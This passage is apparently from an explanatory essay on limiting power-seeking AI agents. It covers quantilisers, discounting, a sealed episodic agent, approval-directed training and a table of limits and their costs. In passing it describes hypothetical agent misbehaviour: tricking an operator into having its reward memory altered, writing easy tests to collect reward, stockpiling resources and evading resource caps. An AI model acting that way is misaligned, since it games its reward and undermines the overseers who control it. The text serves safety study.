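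Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful version called a quantiliser. It starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

Quantilising limits how dangerous the agent can be. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so choosing only among them makes each one 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If people would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000 times, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. A maximiser would take that action every time if it had the highest expected utility.

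The same factor bounds the expected harm, including harm that the utility function leaves out. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to mention some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Quantilisers also avoid the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since that would be good enough. If people would almost never build a maximiser, a quantiliser rarely will either.

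Over many steps, though, the bound can become useless. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and the growth model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each period a person would let the stock double again half the time, and otherwise stop. They would reach 20 doublings about once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with q = 1/2 that values stock can choose the better half of the options in every period, so it doubles the stock every time. If it instead chose a complete plan at the start, the chance of 20 doublings would be at most two in a million. To keep the bound, a long-running agent would have to choose whole plans from a trusted distribution, and those plans would have to include responses to events that nobody expected.

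Finding such a distribution is difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but leaves open how to find a distribution we can trust. It is especially unclear whom to copy when an AI system has no task. A quantiliser based on Uber drivers would move towards places where it was likely to find passengers while it waited, so it would still gather options, though only in ways that drivers normally do.

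Turner adds that people would probably rerun a quantiliser until it did something interesting. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, one in 100 is useful, and all the dangerous plans are among the useful ones. Then one useful plan in 100 is dangerous, even before the quantiliser selects for high expected utility.

### Agents that don't look far ahead

Designers can also make an agent care less about the future. If γ is 0.4 in the growth model, waiting for the stock to double reduces the value of an open-ended plan by 20%, so the agent converts its first unit immediately and accumulates nothing. With the limited task, it still waits ten periods, because converting earlier earns no reward. But it values a reward ten periods away at about a ten-thousandth of its full worth, so a very small penalty would make it give up. Short-sightedness stops open-ended accumulation, but it also makes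 the agent poorly suited to any job that requires patience.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can plan carefully within an episode but gives no weight to anything after it. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step has a reward of zero.

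The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then all its rewards for the episode are fixed, so power outside the room can't increase them. It also has no free time, because the next episode begins only when an operator starts it. It remembers earlier episodes but has no reason to save anything for later ones.

The proof that this works is more complicated than the design, because the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory records, and that it could trick the operator into having someone alter the memory later. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does.

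To rule it out, Cohen and colleagues penalise the agent's models of the world for the memory they need to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a model in which outside events affect the agent's rewards needs more memory than an accurate model of the room alone. Under that assumption, a strong enough penalty makes it as close to certain as they like that the agent will eventually settle on a model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world.

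The proof covers only what the agent eventually does. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the world to make elaborate plans. They also assume that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers from the start. The agent would then have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, so nobody could build this exact agent.

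Even if someone could, the AI's answers might be convincing rather than correct, because its reward depends on what the operator believes. Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable, since people could test the answers and try again without risking a catastrophe. Most of the work people want from AI agents today involves acting outside a sealed room, so the design would be hard to use for it.

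Directing an agent by its overseer's approval is one way to keep the agent short-sighted while its work still takes long-term consequences into account. An approval-directed agent does what its overseer would rate most highly, and the overseer judges where each step will lead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related training method by Farquhar and colleagues, in which outcomes beyond a limited horizon never affect how training changes the system.

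One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments involved test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code. An agent rewarded for passing its own tests could learn to write easy ones. With approval feedback, the agent's training on writing tests depends on whether the overseer thinks the tests are good, not on its later score. They found that this could prevent cheating that earns reward only after several steps.

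An agent of this kind stockpiles before a task only if its overseer approves, so its behaviour depends on how well the overseer understands each step and notices their combined effect. An overseer who approved one doubling after another would have the same problem as the reviewer.

### What limits cost

Most of these limits reduce what an agent can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects making agents optimise less across the board because this would make them worse at planning and at carrying out plans generally. Long runs can also be valuable. OpenAI reports that its long-running model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points, which a short deadline might well have prevented.

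Monitoring preserves more of this usefulness, but it interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has been adjusting them since to reduce unnecessary pauses, though each adjustment risks letting through an action that should have been stopped.

In the AXRP interview, Turner describes the commercial pressure to loosen such limits. He imagines a knob that sets how much impact an AI system may have. Even if someone built it correctly, each company would be tempted to turn it up a little further than its competitors. Many companies would decide independently, and just one turning it too far could cause a disaster. If ten companies each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

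Something similar can happen inside a single company. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. It now distinguishes putting safety ahead of speed internally, which it can do alone, from preventing an industry-wide race to the bottom, which it thinks requires coordination that others can verify.

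The companies can choose cheaper limits if they know when their systems seek power. An agent that does so mainly before it knows its task needs little more than a task or an off switch, while the other cases need limits that continue to apply during the work:

| Limit | Power sought mainly before the task is known | Power sought mainly after | Power sought in both periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
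| Task given before the system starts | Removes the reason to stockpile for other tasks | Almost no effect | Prevents the early stockpile only |
| Run ends on completion | Removes waiting time between tasks, but not before the first | Removes leftover time; fails if the task is open-ended or impossible | Leaves the first wait and the task itself uncovered |
| Deadline | Works if the clock starts when the system does | Limits even open-ended accumulation | Works if one deadline covers the whole run |
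| Cap on resources and permissions | Works, but is hard to set before the task is known | Works, but an open-ended task gives a reason to evade it | The most general limit, as long as it holds |
| Review of irreversible steps | Misses most stockpiling | Can stop harmful uses of power | Acts mainly on the later period |
| Monitoring of whole runs | Works if it covers idle time and tracks totals | Can stop a run after a series of harmless-looking steps | Works in both periods, but can miss things |
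| Satisficer | No reliable reduction | No reliable reduction | No reliable reduction |
| Quantiliser | Depends on what people do while they wait | Bounds the risk if it chooses whole plans | Needs a trusted distribution for both periods |
| Sealed episodic agent | No reason to prepare for later episodes | No use for power outside the room | Covers both in theory; nobody can build the exact design |
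| Approval-directed agent | Stockpiles only if the overseer approves | Acquires more only if the overseer approves | Depends on the overseer throughout |
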